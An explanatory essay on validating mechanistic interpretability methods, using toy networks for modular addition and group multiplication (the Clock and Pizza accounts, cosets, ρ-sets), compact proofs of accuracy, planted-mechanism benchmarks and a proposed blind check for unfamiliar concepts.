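Some outcomes are too rare or too harmful to wait for. Researchers can't confirm a probability estimate of 10⁻¹⁸ by watching for the event, so they would have to test the same estimator on events common enough to count. Success there would be a reason to trust it on rare events, but only to the extent that rare events come about in the same way as the common ones.

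## Trying the tests on networks whose workings are known

Researchers can also try a test on a network they already understand, to see whether it accepts the right explanation and rejects wrong ones. They usually choose small networks trained on algebra, because they can define the task exactly and list every possible input. But researchers disagree about how some of these networks work.

### Adding numbers on a clock

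Modular addition keeps only the remainder of a sum. On a 12-hour clock, for example, 10 + 3 = 1. Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, trained a small transformer to add numbers modulo 113. They showed it 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs, and it eventually got nearly all the others right. From its weights and activations, they concluded that it turns numbers into angles and adds the angles. On the clock, the procedure goes like this:

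1. Each hour is worth 30 degrees, so 10 becomes 300 degrees and 3 becomes 90 degrees.
2. The network stores each angle as its cosine and sine. That makes 10 the point (0.5, −0.87) and 3 the point (0, 1).
3. It combines the points using the formulas for the sum of two angles:

$$\cos(a+b)=\cos a\cos b-\sin a\sin b=0.5\times 0-(-0.87)\times 1=0.87$$

$$\sin(a+b)=\sin a\cos b+\cos a\sin b=-0.87\times 0+0.5\times 1=0.5$$

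4. The result, (0.87, 0.5), is the point at 30 degrees, which is 1 o'clock. The network scores each possible answer by the cosine of its distance from this angle, so 1 scores 1, while 12 and 2 score 0.87.

With 113 numbers on a single circle, the nearest wrong answers would score 0.998, too close to the right answer's 1. The network widens the gap by adding up the scores from five circles with different step sizes. If the clock had a second circle on which each hour covered 150 degrees, the right answer would score 2 in total and the best wrong answer only 1.

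Several tests supported this account. A weighted sum of the five cosines explained 95% of the variance in the network's outputs, and replacing the outputs with this sum cut the error on new pairs to about a fifth of its original value. Ablating the five frequencies reduced performance to chance, while ablating all the others slightly improved it.

### The same answers by another route

A slightly different network can use the same circles differently. Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Clock and the Pizza*, trained transformers to add modulo 59. They called the procedure above the Clock. They found another, the Pizza, in a network whose attention was fixed to weight every input equally.

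The Pizza procedure takes the point halfway between the two numbers. For 10 and 3 this is (0.25, 0.07), which lies inside the circle, 15 degrees round from the zero direction. The midpoints for 11 + 2 and 6 + 7, which also make 1, lie on the same line through the centre, so the network only has to work out which line the midpoint is on. This is difficult when the numbers are opposite each other, because their midpoint is the centre of the circle. For example, 1 + 7 and 2 + 8 have different sums but the same midpoint.

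The two procedures give each possible answer c these scores on one circle, where w is the angle for one step:

$$\text{Clock: }\cos\big(w(a+b-c)\big)\qquad \text{Pizza: }\left|\cos\frac{w(a-b)}{2}\right|\cos\big(w(a+b-c)\big)$$

The extra factor in the Pizza score is 0.97 for 6 + 7 but 0.26 for 10 + 3. A Pizza network's confidence should therefore be much lower for the second sum, while a Clock network's should be the same for both.

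Both networks added correctly and both had circles, so looking for circles couldn't have told them apart. When Zhong and colleagues isolated single circles in the network with fixed attention, the Clock formula explained about 75% of the variance in its outputs, and the Pizza formula explained about 99%. A researcher who had tested only the Clock formula might have been satisfied with it.

Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025) question whether there are two procedures. In *On the geometry and topology of representations*, they re-examined a Clock network and a Pizza network that Zhong and colleagues had released, grouping neurons by frequency instead of studying them one at a time. In both networks, the inputs to a group of neurons formed a flat disc, as expected from the Pizza procedure, and the neurons were most active when the two numbers were close together. The researchers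 conclude that the Clock is possible in theory but doesn't occur naturally. Zhong and colleagues' measurements of the outputs still differ between the networks, so perhaps the networks share this stage and diverge afterwards.

McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025), in *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*, argue that the Clock and the Pizza are two versions of one more abstract algorithm. It resembles the Chinese remainder theorem, which identifies a number from its remainders. For example, 10 is the only number from 0 to 90 that leaves a remainder of 3 when divided by 7 and 10 when divided by 13. Similarly, each frequency in the network narrows the answer down to a set of numbers, and only the right answer is in all the sets. This description may well be true of every network they examined, but it is less specific than the Clock or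 Pizza formula because it doesn't predict how the network's confidence will vary from one sum to another. Whether two networks use the same algorithm therefore depends partly on how detailed the description is meant to be.

They also found that a sum of waves, one for each number, describes the neurons in the first layer better than the products of waves that Nanda and colleagues had used. An explanation can therefore pass several good tests and still be wrong in some details.

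### Matrices or cosets

A similar dispute arose over networks that combine rearrangements. There are 120 ways to rearrange five objects, and doing two in a row always gives one of the same 120. Mathematicians call such a system a group. The network receives two rearrangements and has to output the single rearrangement that has the same effect as doing one and then the other.

Chughtai, Chan and Nanda (2023) proposed in *A Toy Model of Universality* that the network represents each rearrangement as a matrix and multiplies the matrices, which generalises adding angles. With four objects, one can picture the matrices as rotations and reflections of a tetrahedron, since each rearrangement of its corners corresponds to exactly one rotation or reflection. The researchers supported the proposal with ablations.

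Stander and colleagues (2023) explain the same kind of network differently in *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets*. They found that neurons respond to cosets, which here are sets such as "all rearrangements that move object 1 to place 3". A neuron's two inputs roughly cancel out when the combined rearrangement belongs to its set. When they don't cancel, the neuron makes answers outside the set more likely. With enough neurons, only the right answer is left. They supported this explanation with causal interventions.

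Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks*, found that both observations were correct but incomplete. (They are not the Wu and colleagues who replied to Makelov.) In their account, the network learns a set of vectors, called a ρ-set, that the matrices only swap with one another, like the corners of the tetrahedron. The matrices are the ones Chughtai and colleagues described, and the rearrangements that send one corner to a particular place form one of Stander and colleagues' cosets. Wu, Jaburi and colleagues also specify how the neurons work together, which the earlier accounts had left open.

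It also explained the old puzzle of why networks learn one type of four-dimensional matrix much more often than another of the same size. The smallest ρ-set has five vectors for the common type and ten for the rare one. The network needs a neuron for every pair of vectors, so the common type takes 25 neurons and the rare one 100.

Wu and colleagues then repeated Stander and colleagues' interventions on a network for which they knew the coset explanation could not be right, and the results went in the same direction as before. The coset explanation could have failed this test, but the test was still too easy to pass.

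### Turning an explanation into a proof

To compare the explanations more strictly, Wu and colleagues used a method from *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (Gross, Agrawal and colleagues, 2024). The method uses an explanation to prove that the network gets at least a certain share of inputs right. Running the network on every input would also prove this, but it takes a lot of computation, most of which a good explanation should make unnecessary. Researchers judge the explanation by how short the proof is and how close the proved accuracy comes to the real accuracy.

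For the rearrangement networks, the proof has four steps:

1. Build an idealised network that follows the explanation exactly.
2. For each pair of inputs x and y, calculate the margin m(x, y) by which the idealised network prefers the right answer to any other.
3. Calculate a limit d(x, y) on how much the real network's outputs could reduce that margin.
4. Count the pair as proved if the margin is larger than the limit.

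With a group G of 120 rearrangements, the proved accuracy is

$$\frac{\text{number of pairs with } m(x,y)>d(x,y)}{|G|^2},\qquad |G|^2=14{,}400$$

If the idealised network scores the right answer 10 points above any other, and the real network's margin can be at most 6 points smaller, the real network must also be right. If the margin could be 12 points smaller, the proof doesn't count the pair as correct, even though the real network may well get it right.

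Wu and colleagues trained 100 networks on the rearrangements of five objects. Checking every pair proved an accuracy of 100% and took 2.20 seconds on average. The proof based on cosets established only 0% for every network. The proof based on ρ-sets took 0.75 seconds and established 50.4% on average, with nearly 100% for about half the networks and 0% for most of the rest. When the researchers inspected the failures, they found that many of those networks did not fit the explanation. The average for the 55% of networks without such deviations was 91.7%. All 100 networks showed the features that the two earlier papers had described, so the failed proofs revealed a gap that the other evidence had not revealed.

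A tight bound is strong evidence for an explanation, but a poor bound is only weak evidence against it. Wu and colleagues admit that turning an informal explanation into a proof is itself an informal step, and that they may have made needlessly pessimistic assumptions about the cosets. They see proofs and interventions as complementary, because a failed intervention can be strong evidence against an explanation, while a successful one may be little evidence for it.

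Gross and colleagues' own example shows how much a bound can depend on who writes the proof. They trained 151 small transformers to pick the largest of four numbers between 0 and 63. These networks attend more to larger numbers, by a factor of about 3.4 for each step up, and copy whatever they attend to.

| Proof | Proved accuracy | Approximate number of operations |
|---|---|---|
| Run all 16.8 million inputs | 99.9% | 141 trillion |
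| Treat the network's main parts separately | 95.3% | 34 million |
| Also use the account of attention and copying | 70.2% | 2 million |
| The same, without one mathematical trick | 34.9% | 2 million |

The last two proofs use the same understanding of the network and take about the same amount of computation. They differ in how they handle a sum of two quantities. A crude proof adds the worst case for one to the worst case for the other, even if the two can never happen together. The trick partly avoids this and doubles the proved accuracy.

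The same kind of pessimism makes the method hard to extend to larger networks, because the proof has to allow for the worst possible effect of anything the explanation leaves out. Small errors in several parts of a network may mostly cancel out in practice, but the proof has to add them up unless someone can show why they cancel. Gross and colleagues suspect that there is often no short explanation for the cancellation. One remedy they suggest is to accept estimates of typical behaviour instead of guarantees, as ARC has done.

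Their transformer had one layer and lacked some standard parts. Wu and colleagues applied the method to networks with a hidden layer of neurons. They also report that Yip and colleagues (2024) worked out how such neurons compute modular addition and used this to prove limits on the error, with computation that grows only linearly. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) recommends compact proofs for any causal explanation, no matter how researchers arrived at it. All three examples are toy problems, though, and Gross and colleagues left larger models and more complex tasks to future work.

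The method resembles description length in rewarding explanations that leave less to spell out. It also has an advantage for unfamiliar concepts, because a computer can carry out the proof even if nobody finds the explanation natural. But somebody has to turn the explanation into a procedure that saves work. A proof of accuracy also needs a formal definition of success beforehand, and there isn't one for a task like writing an essay with a language model.

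### Planting the truth

If even the Clock is in dispute, it may be safer to build a network around a known mechanism. Tracr, a tool from DeepMind (2023), translates a human-written program directly into a transformer's weights. InterpBench (2024) instead trains networks to follow a chosen mechanism, so their weights look more like those of ordinary networks. In both cases, researchers know what each part does and can measure how much of the mechanism a method finds.

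Two tests gave conflicting results for Korznikov and colleagues' autoencoders, which reconstructed artificial activations fairly well but missed most of the directions planted in them.

Rankings of methods also need enough trials. Suppose one method recovers 14 of 20 planted mechanisms and another recovers 11. The difference is about as large as its standard error, so it could easily be luck. Asiaee therefore proposes testing methods on the same inputs and interventions and calculating a confidence interval for the difference. When he did this, some apparent differences lacked statistical support. He also shows how to test more of the cases where an explanation is likely to fail without biasing its overall score, by giving the oversampled cases less weight.

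Researchers have not agreed on a standard set of tests. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, proposes a framework with five dimensions of evaluation and lists evaluation and benchmarking among the open problems.

### Hiding a known concept

All these mechanisms use concepts that people already had. Nanda and colleagues found the circles partly by applying a Fourier transform, which breaks a pattern down into waves, and mathematicians knew about matrices and cosets long before anyone trained a network on rearrangements. A test may do well on such networks because experts know which explanations to propose and which rivals to rule out. Its success rate there could be much higher than it would be for a concept that nobody recognises.

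The choice of networks can add to this bias. *Beyond Neural Collapse* (2026) calls the circle a robust regularity across studies of modular addition. Yet only 34.31% of the one-layer transformers that Zhong and colleagues trained successfully met their strict standard for circular representations. Between 6% and 12% of those with two to four layers did. The others represented numbers along lines or more complicated curves, and Zhong and colleagues set them aside for later study. Researchers who calibrate their tests only on the circular networks leave out the ones most likely to contain something unfamiliar.

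A blind check would measure how much each test depends on familiarity:

1. One team plants a precisely defined concept in 20 networks and prepares 20 similar networks without it. It seals the definition and the list of which networks are which.
2. A second team receives the networks without being told the concept or the task. The first team replaces meaningful inputs with arbitrary symbols, so that the numbers in an addition problem no longer come in order.
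3. Any language model that writes descriptions must also lack the concept. The teams could train a small one on text that doesn't mention it.
4. The second team decides which variables and descriptions each test certifies, and records its answers before anyone opens the definition.
5. A third team does the same work but knows which concept to look for.

Suppose interchange interventions confirm the concept in 18 of the 20 networks that have it when the informed team runs them, and in 15 when the blind team does. If label scores drop from 17 with the informed team to 4 with the blind team, they depend far more on somebody already having the concept. The 20 networks without the concept would show whether a test also confirms concepts that aren't there.

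Anthropic's auditing task was only partly blind. Nobody had told the agents about the planted motive, but the verbalizer was not blind to it. The motive is also easy to describe in English.

A full blind check is hard because people can't forget what they know. Scrambling the order of the numbers would stop a simple Fourier transform from working, but a mathematician who plotted the network's representations might still see a circle and guess the rest. The first team could instead have a computer generate the concepts. It could choose a rule at random, such as one that depends on eight properties of the input in a way nobody has used before, and train a network on a task that needs the rule. The team could then mark explanations against the exact definition, even though no human had held the concept. But a random rule may be quite unlike the concepts that networks learn from real data, so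 a test that passed this check could still fail on those concepts.
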